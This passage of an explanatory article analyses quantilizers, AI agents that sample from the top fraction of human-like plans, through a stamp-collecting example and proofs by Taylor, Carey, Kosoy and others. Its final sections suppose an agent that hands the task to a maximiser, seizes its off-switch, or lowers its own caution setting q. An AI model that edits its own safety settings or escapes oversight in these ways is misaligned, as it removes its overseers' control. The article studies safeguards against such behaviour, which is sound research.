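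With a constant score, the order of the list matters even more. The card errors make up exactly 10% of D, so the quantilizer types the wrong card number every time if they come first and never if they come last. The scheme can again have any probability from 0 to 1%. Carey's bound still holds in all these cases, since no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was for a person, but agents that satisfy the bound can behave very differently.

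A collector might try to make the agent safer through the order of the tied plans, for instance by putting the cheapest first. This concentrates the probability on fewer plans, so if the cheapest stamps are often stolen, purchases of stolen stamps may become up to ten times as likely. Splitting the probability among the tied plans in proportion to D keeps the largest multiplier as low as possible. With the cap of 100 stamps, this makes every tied plan 1.43 times as likely as before. Because the probabilities of the tied plans must add up to 100%, any rule that makes one of them less likely than this has to make another more likely.

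In practice, exact ties would be rare, because some plans are more reliable than others. Suppose an ordinary order has a 98% chance of delivering its 100 stamps, and a bulk order has a 99% chance of delivering its 1,000. The harmful scheme targets so many collectors that it has a 99.99% chance of bringing in at least 100 stamps. With the cap, the expected scores are 98, 99 and 99.99. The scheme ranks first again and has a probability of 1%, so the cap hasn't helped.

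The small differences could also help the collector. If there were a 10% chance that the police would stop this fraud before any albums arrived, its score would be 90. It would then rank below the ordinary purchases, and the quantilizer would never choose it. So under a cap, a slight difference in reliability can make the scheme either ten times as likely as it was for a person or impossible.

To restore the ties, the collector could cap the expected number of stamps instead of the number that arrives. With a cap of 90, the ordinary purchase, the bulk purchase and the scheme all score 90, and the scheme's probability returns to 0.14%. But this makes the prize draw eligible again, because its expected number of stamps also reaches the cap. If 5% of people enter it, as before, the quantilizer enters it about 7% of the time.

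Rounding the scores avoids both problems in this example. The collector could score each plan by its chance of bringing in at least 100 stamps, rounded to the nearest 10%. The purchases and the almost certain scheme then tie at 100%, and the prize draw rounds down to 0%.

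## What can be proved when the harm is unknown

Penalties and rounded scores help only if the collector knows roughly which plans to worry about. Suppose instead that any plan could do harm that nobody has written down and the agent can't predict. The collector knows only that a person sent to get stamps does little harm on average. Taylor used this assumption to prove a limit on the average harm a quantilizer would do.

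### A limit on expected harm

Write c(a) for the hidden cost of plan a, measured in stamps and never negative. A quantilizer, as its definition ensures, takes no plan more than 1/q times as often as a person does. If we multiply both sides of this inequality by c(a) and add up over all the plans, we get Taylor's bound:

$$
\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)
$$

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the imitator's. If people do an average of 20 stamps' worth of unseen harm per attempt, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 200 on average. The step from single plans to averages works only if costs are never negative, because multiplying by a negative cost would reverse the inequality.

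Any quantity that can't be negative can replace c. It could be the number of collectors defrauded or the chance of some disaster. If it is the chance of a disaster, the bound reduces to the limit on the multiplier for a known mistake.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent ranks the plans. If a quantilizer ranks a plan highly because of a fake dealer's advert, it may get no stamps, but its expected hidden harm is still at most ten times a person's. The proof does depend on D, the agent's model of human behaviour. If that model is wrong, the bound is relative to the model's predictions and not to what people actually do.

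The bound describes the worst case, and the actual harm is often lower. As with known mistakes, the quantilizer reaches the full factor of ten only if all the harm comes from plans above the cutoff, such as the harmful scheme.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proves a similar guarantee for its threshold agent by counting corrupt states instead of averaging harm. Rewards run from 0 to 1. At worst, every corrupt state that passes the threshold has a true reward of 0, while every other state that passes has a true reward of at least the threshold. Suppose 1,000 states pass a threshold of 0.9 and 10 of them are corrupt. The agent's average true reward is then at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891. If only 20 states pass a threshold of 0.99 and they include the same 10 corrupt ones, the guarantee drops to 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.495. Raising the threshold weakens the guarantee here because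 the corrupt states all still pass and make up a larger share of the states that remain.

### Why no other agent gets more stamps under the same limit

Suppose the collector will accept up to ten times the expected hidden harm from a person's actions, and wants this limit to hold whatever the hidden harm turns out to be. Then, by Taylor's optimality theorem, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 has the highest expected number of stamps of all the agents that meet this limit.

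The proof starts by turning the limit on costs into a limit on probabilities. Imagine an agent that takes some plan more than ten times as often as people do. The hidden costs might happen to fall entirely on that plan, and then the agent's expected cost would be more than ten times a person's. An agent that meets the limit for every possible set of costs must therefore satisfy, for every plan,

$$
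P(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}
$$

where P(a) is the agent's probability of choosing the plan. It remains to get as many stamps as possible within these allowances. The best way is to give the top plan its full allowance, then the next plan, and so on until the probabilities add up to 100%. This is exactly what a quantilizer does. In the base table, the harmful scheme has an allowance of 1% and the bulk purchase has more than enough to take the other 99%. Moving any probability from the scheme to the bulk purchase would cost stamps.

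So the theorem favours the quantilizer partly because it commits fraud as often as the limit allows. An agent that always bought in bulk would meet the limit too, since it makes the bulk purchase only about five times as likely as it is for a person. It would get 1,000 stamps instead of 1,990 and never defraud anyone. A collector who knows that fraud is harmful should prefer it. The theorem ranks it lower because the theorem assumes no knowledge of where the harm is, and on that assumption the bulk purchase is as suspect as the scheme. (If the collector tightened the limit to a factor of about five, a quantilizer with q = 0.199 would still get nearly 1,500 stamps.)

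Always buying in bulk looks safe in the table only because the table treats all bulk purchases as one plan. Suppose there are 199 dealers, each used by 0.1% of people, and the agent always orders from the one it ranks first. It is now 1,000 times as likely as a person to use that dealer. Suppose also that this dealer sells stolen goods, and that this accounts for all the hidden harm people do, which averages 20 stamps' worth per person. Each order from the dealer then does 20,000 stamps' worth of harm, and the agent does that much every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that splits its probability evenly among the dealers uses this one about 0.5% of the time, so its expected harm is about 100 stamps' worth.

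With 1,990 dealers, the fixed choice could cost 200,000 per order, and this figure has no upper limit as the number of plans grows. Carey concludes more generally that when actions form a continuum, any agent that settles on a single action can do arbitrarily badly. This includes an agent that picks the action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behaviour, because it chooses the same action every time, even if that action is quite ordinary.

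The adversary in these arguments represents ignorance about the harm, and nobody has to be plotting against the collector. If most dealers are honest, an agent that always uses the same one will usually do fine, unless the feature that ranks that dealer first is connected with the harm. For example, the dealer might have the most stamps to sell because they were stolen.

### How harmful the scheme has to be

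The bound doesn't tell the collector whether the extra stamps are worth the extra harm. To find out, suppose that the harmful scheme does h stamps' worth of hidden harm and the other four plans do none. The average true values are then:

| Agent | Average true value | If h = 50,000 | If h = 150,000 | If h = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 351 − 0.001h | 301 | 201 | −649 |
| Quantilizer (q = 0.1) | 1,990 − 0.01h | 1,490 | 490 | −8,010 |
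| Maximiser (same five plans) | 100,000 − h | 50,000 | −50,000 | −900,000 |

The quantilizer beats the maximiser when 1,990 − 0.01h is greater than 100,000 − h, so h must exceed 99,000. When h is 99,000, the scheme's true value is 1,000, the same as a bulk purchase. The quantilizer beats the imitator when 0.009h is less than 1,639, so h must be below about 182,000. The quantilizer is therefore the best of the three agents only when h is between 99,000 and about 182,000.

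This range is narrow but not absurd. The scheme takes 100,000 stamps from other collectors, so the harm is at least 100,000 if their stamps matter as much as the collector's. With some distress and a few police investigations included, h could easily be 150,000. If the scheme killed people instead, h would be far above the range and the imitator would be the best of the three, though leaving all three switched off would be better still.

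Other values of q move these limits.

| q | Average true value | Best of the three when h is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,900 − 0.1h | 99,000 and about 106,600 |
| 0.1 | 1,990 − 0.01h | 99,000 and about 182,100 |
| 0.2 | 1,495 − 0.005h | 99,000 and 286,000 |
| 0.7 | 499 − 0.0014h | about 99,600 and 344,300 |
| 0.9 | 390 − 0.0011h | about 99,700 and 351,000 |

At milder settings, the quantilizer can beat the imitator even if the scheme is much more harmful. At q = 0.9, the quantilizer drops only the card errors, which are worth nothing, so its true value is the imitator's divided by 0.9. The quantilizer therefore does better whenever the imitator's true value is positive. So in this example, a collector willing to run the imitator can always do better with some quantilizer. This may not hold if the plans that get no stamps have some hidden benefit.

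### Goodhart's law

The stamp count is a reasonable measure of the collector's satisfaction as long as people are the ones buying the stamps. It fails for plans like the scheme, which a strong optimiser is especially likely to find. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Vanessa Kosoy, in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018), describes quantilization as a defence against the "extremal" form of the law, in which aggressively optimising a stand-in for the real goal leads outside the region where the stand-in is useful. The base distribution defines that region.

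Taylor had made the connection in a post that LessWrong dates to January 2016. Treat the stated utility U as an estimate of the true value V, and suppose we know only that the estimate is off by at most k on average when people choose the actions:

$$
\sum_a D(a)\,\lvert U(a) - V(a)\rvert \le k
$$

Among agents that act, a quantilizer has the highest guaranteed true value. In the worst case the estimate is never too low, since an underestimate would make the true value higher than the stated one. The error is then a hidden loss that averages k under D. An agent that is up to m times as likely as a person to choose any given plan may lose up to mk on average, so it should get as much stated utility as it can for whatever m it accepts. By the optimality theorem, a quantilizer with q = 1/m does this. Taylor adds the option of doing nothing, which is better if even the best quantilizer has a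 negative guaranteed value.

For the stamp collector, the guarantee at q = 0.1 is 1,990 − 10k. This is the break-even formula with k in place of 0.001h, because the scheme is one of the worst places for the error to fall. If k is between 99 and 279, q = 0.2 gives the best guarantee. As k increases to 342 and then 351, the best q rises to 0.7 and then 0.9. Above 351, the collector should leave the agent off.

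If k is below 99, the best guarantee comes from running the scheme every time. With k = 50, for example, the scheme brings in 100,000 stamps and can do at most 50,000 stamps' worth of harm, since one person in 1,000 runs it. A collector who underestimates k may therefore choose a q that is far too small. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of how to estimate the expected error, which is hard in this example. A record of 1,000 human attempts has about a 37% chance of containing no case of the scheme. If the scheme is the only source of hidden harm, the collector would then estimate k as zero and conclude there was no reason to hold back.

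The effect of lowering q depends on how large the errors are at the top of the ranking. With h = 150,000, the quantilizer's true value rises from 201 at q = 1 to 745 at q = 0.2, then falls to 490 at q = 0.1, −4,100 at q = 0.01 and −50,000 at q = 0.001. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results on this pattern for machine learning, where a training objective stands in for the real goal. They concern the average true value of options that score above some quantile of that objective, which is what a quantilizer gets. If extreme errors are rare compared with extreme true values, selecting harder keeps helping. As the errors become more heavy-tailed (very large ones become more common), selection first becomes useless and then harmful. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions, and nobody knows which family describes the hidden costs of a real task.

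Another response to Goodhart's law is to limit what the agent can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the stand-in will cause a catastrophe unless the designer uses an astronomical amount of information to specify it. A policy chosen without any information about the goal would do better. Under what the paper calls Goldilocks' law, even a modest amount of information is enough to specify a stand-in that improves on present performance, provided the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

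A stamp maximiser that could only place orders with known dealers would buy in bulk every time and have no way to run the scheme. A quantilizer needs no such restriction on its abilities, because its design limits how often it departs from what people do. But unlike the restricted maximiser, it needs a good model of people.

### When the score may leave out benefits too

So far the score has omitted only harms, but it could also omit benefits, such as a friendship with a dealer or a donation to a museum. Carey's paper extends Taylor's analysis to cover these. In what Carey calls a robust reward problem, an agent has a set of possible actions, a stated utility U, a distribution D of human demonstrations, and a set of possible values for I, the unstated part of the goal. The true value is U + I, so a negative I is a hidden harm and a positive I is a hidden benefit.

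The agent must do well for every I in the set that satisfies one condition:

$$
\sum_a D(a)\,I(a) \ge -k
$$

Carey calls such demonstrations k-adequate. A good teacher may leave things out of the instructions, but must then get them roughly right when demonstrating the task. Without some such condition, no agent could guarantee anything. The best agent has the highest true value in its worst case. Which agent that is depends on how good or bad the unstated part can be for any single plan.

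The next table gives the guarantees in the stamp example with k = 100.

| Possible values of the unstated part | Imitator | Quantilizer (q = 0.1) | Maximiser (same five plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most +20, with no limit on losses | 251 | 810 | −19,980 |
| At least −1,000, with no limit on benefits | 251 | 990 | 99,000 |
| At least −150,000, with no limit on benefits | 251 | −148,010 | −50,000 |
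| No limit either way | 251 | None | None |

The imitator's guarantee is always 351 − 100 = 251, because the imitator chooses each plan as often as people do, and k-adequacy is a condition on the average over plans weighted by how often people choose them.

**Benefits have a ceiling.** Suppose no plan has an unstated benefit above some number b. Then b − I(a), the amount by which a plan falls short of the ceiling, is never negative, so Taylor's bound applies to it. People fall short by at most k + b on average, so the quantilizer falls short by at most (k + b)/q. Its guarantee is therefore

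$$
\sum_a Q_q(a)\,U(a) + b - \frac{k+b}{q}
$$

With k = 100 and b = 20, this is 1,990 + 20 − 1,200, or 810. Without hidden benefits, it would be 990. The possibility of benefits lowers the guarantee because small benefits in ordinary purchases can offset a larger harm in the scheme, leaving the human average at −100.

To show that no other agent has a better guarantee, Carey puts the loss on whichever plan the agent makes more likely by the largest factor and gives every other plan the full benefit b. If that factor is 1/q, the agent's unstated value is no better than the guarantee for a quantilizer with that q. Its stated utility can't be higher than that quantilizer's either, by the same filling argument as in Taylor's theorem. So some quantilizer always has the best guarantee, but the best value of q may be 1, which is imitation. An agent that ever takes an action no person would take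 has no guarantee, because the demonstrations don't limit how bad that action could be.

**Losses are capped.** Suppose instead that no plan can lose more than some amount L, for example because the AI can only spend from a prepaid card. A maximiser is then guaranteed at least its top score minus L. With L = 1,000, that is 99,000 for the maximiser in the table, far more than the imitator's 251. If L is 150,000, imitation has the better guarantee.

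The plans that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps might all lose the full L, while the plans it drops have benefits large enough to make the human average acceptable. The quantilizer's guarantee is then 1,990 − L, which is lower than the maximiser's 100,000 − L.

Carey's proof covers any agent by splitting its behaviour into two parts. It finds the plan whose probability the agent has reduced by the largest factor, say to a fraction λ of its probability for a person. The agent's behaviour is then a mixture of pure imitation, with weight λ, and something else that never takes this plan. Carey assigns the full loss L to everything in the second part and puts compensating benefits on the plan it avoids. The agent's true value is then at most

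$$
\lambda\,(\text{imitator's guarantee}) + (1-\lambda)\,(\text{maximiser's guarantee})
$$

A weighted average can't exceed the larger of its two parts, so no mixture of imitation and maximising does better than the better of the two. Carey's stronger theorem, that no agent can beat either guarantee, is too strong, since the maximiser's 99,000 exceeds the imitator's 251. The weaker result is still enough for Carey's conclusion that a quantilizer between the two extremes has no advantage here.

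**If neither the hidden harm nor the unstated benefit has a limit**, only the imitator has any guarantee. Suppose that one person in 1,000, among those who end up with no stamps, telephones an elderly dealer, realises that he has had a stroke and calls an ambulance. The sale falls through, but the unstated benefit is worth a million stamps. Suppose also that the harmful scheme does a million stamps' worth of hidden harm. The two are equally rare among people, so they cancel out and the imitator's average true value is 351.

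A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never makes the telephone call, because the call brings in no stamps. It runs the scheme 1% of the time, which does 10,000 of harm on average, so its true value is 1,990 − 10,000, or −8,010. If we make both the benefit and the harm ten times as large, the imitator still averages 351 and the quantilizer falls to −98,010. We can keep increasing both indefinitely without violating k-adequacy.

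The problem remains at a milder setting. At q = 0.95, the quantilizer chooses the scheme about 5% more often than people do and the telephone call about half as often. Their effects no longer cancel, so large enough stakes can make the expected loss as large as we like. Carey's general proof uses the same argument. An agent that doesn't behave exactly like D must take some plan more often than people do and another less often. If the first plan does a large harm and the second brings a benefit, sized so that they cancel under D, the agent's expected loss grows in proportion to the stakes.

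### What it takes to restore a guarantee

Carey's result for the unlimited case is correct, but it assumes that we know only the average harm net of benefits. If we also know that human harms average at most 100 before subtracting benefits, Taylor's bound applies to the harms alone. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer's harms then average at most 1,000. It may still do worse than the imitator because it may forgo the telephone call.

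A limit on how much the unstated part varies also works. Let σ be its standard deviation when people choose the actions. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

$$
\sum_a P(a)\,I(a) \;\ge\; -k - \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_a \frac{P(a)^2}{D(a)} - 1
$$

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far an agent's choices differ from people's. For a quantilizer it is at most 1/q − 1, so with q = 0.1 the loss is at most k + 3σ. For the maximiser that always runs the scheme, χ² is 999 and the loss could be k + 32σ. In the telephone call example, σ is about 45,000 stamps, so the quantilizer's guarantee is very weak.

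*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this measure in a method that rewards an agent for its score and penalises its chi-squared divergence from a base policy, the behaviour the agent starts from. For tasks with many steps, the divergence compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. The paper proves that this method can improve the unknown true reward when the score meets the paper's definition of a correlated proxy. A quantilizer is still the best choice if we know only the average hidden harm, but not necessarily under these other assumptions.

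### Which assumption fits real tasks

Taylor had already worried about ordinary actions with very large hidden effects. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly when the actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Butterfly effects could produce such a distribution. Suppose that ordering stamps on a Tuesday instead of a Wednesday changes who meets whom, and eventually changes history. When people choose the day, the enormous goods and harms roughly cancel out. A quantilizer that favours some of these actions over others could keep most of the harms and lose the benefits. The stamp count has no obvious connection with such distant effects, so the selection would probably be close to random with respect to them and keep the benefits too, but the proofs can't rule out an unlucky connection.

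Carey thinks it is unrealistic in general to assume a limit on losses, because people and AI systems can do astronomical harm. For a fully general task that an AI does on its own, Carey thinks the right model has no limit either way, since even demonstrated actions can have complex effects far into the future. Only imitation is safe in theory for such a task.

Carey leaves open whether a ceiling on benefits is realistic for some narrower tasks. For such tasks, doing somewhat better than a person must be enough. The person must convey everything important through either the score or the demonstrations, and the AI must not reduce the frequency of very large benefits that nobody has noticed. The score must also rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation.

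Buying stamps seems to meet these conditions fairly well. A purchase rarely brings anyone an enormous unseen benefit, and a collector would be content with somewhat more stamps than a person could get. The demonstrations are the weak point, because the agent can learn from them how rarely people run frauds but little about how much harm each fraud does. Carey thought experiments should address whether more important tasks meet the conditions, and went on to test quantilizers on three simulated tasks.

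## Repeated choices, inaccurate imitation and plans at the top of the ranking

Taylor's limit on harm applies to a single choice and assumes an accurate model of what people do. But a collector who runs the agent for a year has it make many choices, and no model learned from records of human behaviour is exactly right. Critics have also asked why the agent keeps the highest-scoring plans at all, and whether it might hand the job to a maximiser.

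### Many choices in a row

Suppose the harmful scheme has three steps: open a dealer account, offer collectors free valuations by post, and keep the albums they send. One person in ten opens an account, one in ten of those offers valuations, and one in ten of those keeps the albums. Everyone who stops partway buys stamps normally. The scheme's probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, as in the base table.

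An agent that quantilizes each step separately at q = 0.1 runs the scheme every time. If a person took over after the account was opened, they would have a 1% chance of carrying out the scheme and getting its 100,000 stamps. That chance brings the expected value of opening an account to about 1,250 stamps, which is more than a bulk purchase yields, so the people who open one fill the top tenth of the ranking. At the next step, the people who offer valuations fill the top tenth, and at the step after that, the people who keep the albums do. Each step becomes ten times as likely, so the whole scheme becomes 1,000 times as likely. An agent that quantilized only once, over complete plans, would run the scheme 1% of the time.

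In general, n separate choices can make a sequence up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. To limit that factor to ten, the q for each choice has to be about 0.46 with three choices and about 0.977 with 100. When q is about 0.977, the agent still types the wrong card number 7.9% of the time.

Repetition doesn't compound like this when the choices are unrelated and their harms add up. Over 100 such purchases, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 commits one fraud on average and a person commits 0.1, so the quantilizer's expected harm is still ten times the person's, although its chance of committing at least one fraud is 63%. A comment under *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, warns about correlated episodes, such as successive days of stock trading, where the harms can multiply.

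A series of choices can cause harm even if each choice is harmless on its own. Suppose the family can afford nine bulk purchases but not ten. If people choose afresh each time, they make ten in a row about once in ten million attempts. A quantilizer that treats each purchase as a new task makes all ten 90% of the time. Quantilizing over all ten purchases together would limit that probability to about one in a million.

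One reply is that D should depend on what has already happened. Few people with an empty bank account would make a tenth bulk purchase, so an agent that predicts what people do in that position would seldom make one either. But almost nobody has made nine bulk purchases in a row, so the agent's model of what a person would do next is mostly guesswork.

Quantilizing over whole plans avoids the problem but gives up much of the benefit. Only 12% of people would make four or more bulk purchases out of ten, so, leaving the scheme aside, an agent that picks from the top tenth of ten-purchase plans usually makes four or five. The agent also has to rank complete plans, each of which includes a response to everything the dealers might do. If only one person in a million would succeed at a task, the agent needs a q of about one in a million to succeed reliably, and its expected harm could then be up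 to a million times a person's.

Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, suggests generating the plan step by step while giving each plan the same probability as the whole-plan quantilizer does. In the three-step example, the agent would open a dealer account about 11% of the time but go on to keep the albums only 1% of the time. A reader doubted that this avoids the difficulty, since there are few exact ways to split a distribution over plans into steps. To choose the first step, the agent must already know how likely each option is to lead to a plan in the top tenth. If it only has estimates, their errors can also compound.

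### Kosoy's proposals for sequential tasks

Kosoy's approach, from 2018, limits where the agent ends up instead of what it does at each step. It treats the task as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among states and each action sets the odds of the next state. The hidden cost belongs to the states. The agent looks for the policy π, a rule for acting in every state, that maximises

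$$
\sum_s Z_\pi(s)\,R(s) \;-\; \eta \,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}
$$

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, $Z_\pi(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends there, and $Z_\sigma(s)$ is the share a person would spend. The number η is the average hidden cost when a person is in charge. The second term is the largest hidden cost the agent could incur, given how much more often it visits some state than a person would.

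In the stamp example, suppose only the final state counts and the scheme does 150,000 stamps' worth of harm, so η is 150. A policy that always carries out the scheme reaches the scheme's final state 1,000 times as often as a person does and has a true value of −50,000. A policy that carries it out 1% of the time has a true value of 490. These values are the same as for a single choice, however many steps the scheme takes.

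Kosoy proved that, when each step's reward counts for less than the previous one's by a constant factor, the best policy can depend only on the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random. An algorithm can approximate the best policy as closely as desired in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, then showed that an exact solution can also be found in polynomial time. So the sequential version isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning, although a realistic stamp market would have an enormous number of states.

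The guarantee also depends on what information the states include. If they include the family's bank balance, the formula heavily penalizes an empty account, because people rarely reach that state. Without the balance, the ten bulk purchases count as ten visits to the same harmless state.

In 2021 Kosoy proposed a scheme for an AI that shares a keyboard with its user. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, explains it in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. Its main rule is that the AI shouldn't make things worse than letting the user work alone, judged by the user's own beliefs. The user regularly reports how likely she is to succeed or fail, and when, if she continues alone. The AI watches her work and learns to predict both what she would do and how she would later judge it.

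Suppose the user puts the risk of an irreversible disaster in the next hour at 1% or less. The AI draws five samples of what she might do in that hour and carries out the one it expects to leave her most optimistic. The risk is then at most 5%. The AI takes over only if it can show the likely gain outweighs the extra risk, and it repeats the calculation every hour.

Repetition is less dangerous here because the AI scores actions by how optimistic the collector would be about them. If it scored them by stamp count, opening a dealer account would look good because it might lead to 100,000 stamps. A collector who regards fraud as a failure would become less optimistic as the scheme took shape, so the AI would rank its steps lower. A commenter under the post credits Kosoy with the point that relying on the user's judgement avoids the problem of iteration. The commenter thinks that without this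 reliance, repeated quantilization could produce an unaligned intelligence that picks whichever human-like behaviours serve its purposes.

Byrnes doubts that anyone can build the predictor safely. To predict a user who is about to write down a new idea, the AI must already have had the idea and worked out its consequences. Byrnes argues that this takes a system that learns by rewarding its own useful thoughts, and that such a system would by default find reasons to seize control of its off-switch. Kosoy agrees that the AI needs something of this kind and is trying to formalise it, but doesn't think it invalidates the approach.

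Byrnes is also suspicious of a proof that rules out such behaviour without discussing it. Kosoy compares it to a proof in cryptography, which covers every possible attack within the model's assumptions without having to list them. The comparison seems fair, but the proof depends heavily on its assumptions, including that the user judges rare disasters accurately. If the true risk is 4% an hour and the user reports 1%, five samples could raise the true risk to 20% an hour.

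### When the model of people is wrong

Suppose a learned model gives the harmful scheme a probability of 0.3%, although only 0.1% of people would run it. An imitator that uses this model runs the scheme 0.3% of the time. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the upper limit on the probability of running the scheme rises from 1% to 3%, which is 30 times the true human rate. At q = 0.01, the limit rises from 10% to 30%.

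An error of 0.2 percentage points is tiny by most measures of a model's accuracy and would be hard to detect. A sample of 1,000 human attempts contains one case of the scheme on average if the true rate is 0.1%, and three if it is 0.3%. But even at 0.3%, about a fifth of such samples contain at most one case.

The error is worse for plans that no person would follow. If the model gives such a plan a probability of 0.01%, the quantilizer may follow it 0.1% of the time. The human rate is zero, so no multiple of it can bound this error. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that the danger grows as q shrinks, because an agent that searches rarer samples is more likely to find something that isn't human at all, such as an imitation of a deceptive AI posing as a person. A reader replied that the purely statistical trade-off is probably unimportant compared with the risk that the training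 data were unsafe to begin with.

Some writers think that a very capable imitator would be dangerous even without quantilization. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that advanced imitation of humans could cause extinction, and argues that each is mistaken. If Cohen and Hutter are right, sampling from the base distribution probably won't cause extinction. That doesn't establish that a quantilizer is safe, because an error that the imitator makes once in 1,000 attempts can occur once in 100 when the quantilizer chooses.

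The options come from a model of people, so the agent shouldn't be able to pad the list with thousands of trivial variations on a dangerous plan. A reader of *Explained Simply* compares such padding to the way children who earn points for trying new foods argue that a small change to an old food makes it a new one. Even if the model describes the plan in 1,000 slightly different versions, their probabilities should still add up to 0.1%.

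Opinions differ on how hard it would be to build a quantilizer. In a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AI called training a quantilizer an open problem. Commenters under *Explained Simply* think it is enough to sample from a trusted imitator and reject whatever scores too low, which assumes that the imitator is trustworthy.

### Where the spread of human actions comes from

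In an online discussion, Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for work on decision theory, raised a different problem, which comes with more accurate models of people. If machine learning becomes very good at predicting people, it should predict that the human will almost certainly do one particular thing, which leaves the quantilizer nothing to choose from. If the predictions are less good, the alternatives reflect the quirks of the learning algorithm more than anything about the human. Dai considered asking the person to act at random on purpose, but didn't see how they could.

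Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, admitted to having no great answer, but noted that people could have followed many plans that they didn't, often because they happened to think of something else rather than because they considered and rejected those plans. Shah therefore suggested varying the person's starting conditions and recording what the predictor outputs each time. The person might see a list of options in a different order, feel slightly warmer or colder, or have just thought of some random word. The resulting spread of actions would serve as D.

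For the stamp collector, this could mean changing which dealer's catalogue is on top of the pile. The variations must be irrelevant to the decision. In Shah's own counterexample, an imaginary change in temperature leads someone to make a worse decision about whether to wear a jacket. Shah thought the method would be fine in most cases, perhaps with different variations for different kinds of task.

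Dai's question poses less of a problem if D describes many people, because the 1,000 people behind the base table would do different things even if a model could predict each of them perfectly. But the quantilizer is then selecting among people as well as plans, and the people who get the most stamps may include the most dishonest. Another participant in the discussion suggested replacing the model of humans with a rule that makes an action more probable the less it affects the agent's ability to achieve other goals. This would avoid Dai's problem, but it would also lose the information about unwritten rules that human behaviour provides.

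### Cutting off the top of the ranking

In the base table, all the known harm comes from the plan with the most stamps. A reader of *Explained Simply* asks whether sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles would be better than sampling from the top tenth. In the table, this works because everyone in that band makes a bulk purchase. The agent gets 1,000 stamps every time and never runs the scheme, but it gives up the 990 stamps that the scheme added to the average.

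AISafety.info calls the idea plausible and says it would probably make a quantilizer-like system safer. But it also says there is no provable guarantee that the cut helps, at least without many extra assumptions about the utility function or the base distribution.

Taylor's limit on harm still holds after the cut. The band still contains a tenth of D, so no plan in it becomes more than ten times as likely as it was for a person. But the optimality theorem no longer applies, because some other agent now gets more stamps under the same limit. If nobody knows which plans are harmful, the collector gets fewer stamps without a better guarantee against harm. The band also includes plans between the 85th and 90th percentiles, which an ordinary quantilizer would have dropped, and any harm in these becomes up to ten times as likely.

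A reply under *Explained Simply* makes a similar point, that in most cases the lower region would probably contain bad actions too. Suppose a few people defraud a single collector of exactly 1,000 stamps. This fraud would rank with the bulk purchases and become about five times as likely, with or without the cut. The size of the cut also matters. If 6% of people ran the large scheme, discarding the top 5% would leave enough of them in the band for the agent to run it 10% of the time. That would still be much better than an ordinary quantilizer's 60%.

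Gillen found a set of assumptions under which a cut is the best policy. Taylor's argument about errors in the score assumes only a limit on their average size. Gillen assumes that the agent also has a probability distribution for the true value of each plan, and that these distributions are fairly reliable for ordinary behaviour:

$$
\sum_a D(a)\,\bigl[-\log \varphi(V(a)\mid a)\bigr] \le B
$$

Here φ(v | a) is the probability density that the agent's estimate gives to plan a having true value v. The term in brackets is large when the true value is unlikely under the estimate, so B limits how surprising the true values are on average. The agent then looks for the choice probabilities with the highest guaranteed true value, allowing for more surprise as it moves away from D.

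Suppose the agent estimates that a bulk purchase is worth 1,000 stamps, with a standard deviation of 50, and that the scheme is worth 100,000, with a standard deviation of a million. A true value of −900,000 would be only one standard deviation below the estimate for the scheme, but about 18,000 below the estimate for the bulk purchase. The limit on surprise therefore easily allows the scheme to be a disaster but almost rules out a disastrous bulk purchase, so the agent can get the best guarantee by leaving the scheme out.

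Gillen computed the best policy numerically for some artificial examples. Some of these policies were ordinary quantilizers, and others excluded the top-ranked plans because their estimates were too noisy. If the agent knew exactly how the true values and the errors were distributed, it could work out the best percentile and choose the plan there without randomizing. But Gillen warns that small mistakes in those distributions can change the answer a lot. To use a cut, a collector needs to know something about where the score is unreliable, which Taylor's theorem doesn't assume.

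### Handing the task to a maximiser

A plan to build a stamp maximiser and have it collect the stamps could rank near the top. A satisficer with a target of 100 stamps may even prefer this plan, since an ordinary order might arrive only 98% of the time, while a powerful maximiser would almost certainly succeed. A quantilizer's chance of choosing the plan also depends on how often people would choose it.

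If one person in a million would build and launch such a maximiser, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so on each attempt. The limit on average harm also holds, because the hidden harm of building something includes any harm it later causes. The same reasoning applies to seizing money or computers to get more stamps. MIRI expects a quantilizer to be less likely to do this if such actions are rare under D.

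But this limit is low only if the human rate is low. If 1% of people would now leave the purchase to a software agent that pursues stamps as hard as it can, the quantilizer may do so 10% of the time.

A more likely route is for the agent to change its own settings, the weakness that *Embedded Agency* points out. Suppose 2% of people with access to the settings would lower q from 0.1 to 0.01 before buying anything. Lowering q raises the expected number of stamps to 10,900, so it ranks above a bulk purchase, and the quantilizer does it 20% of the time. If the quantilizer gets the same opportunity in ten sessions, the chance that it lowers q at least once is 89%, compared with 18% for a person.

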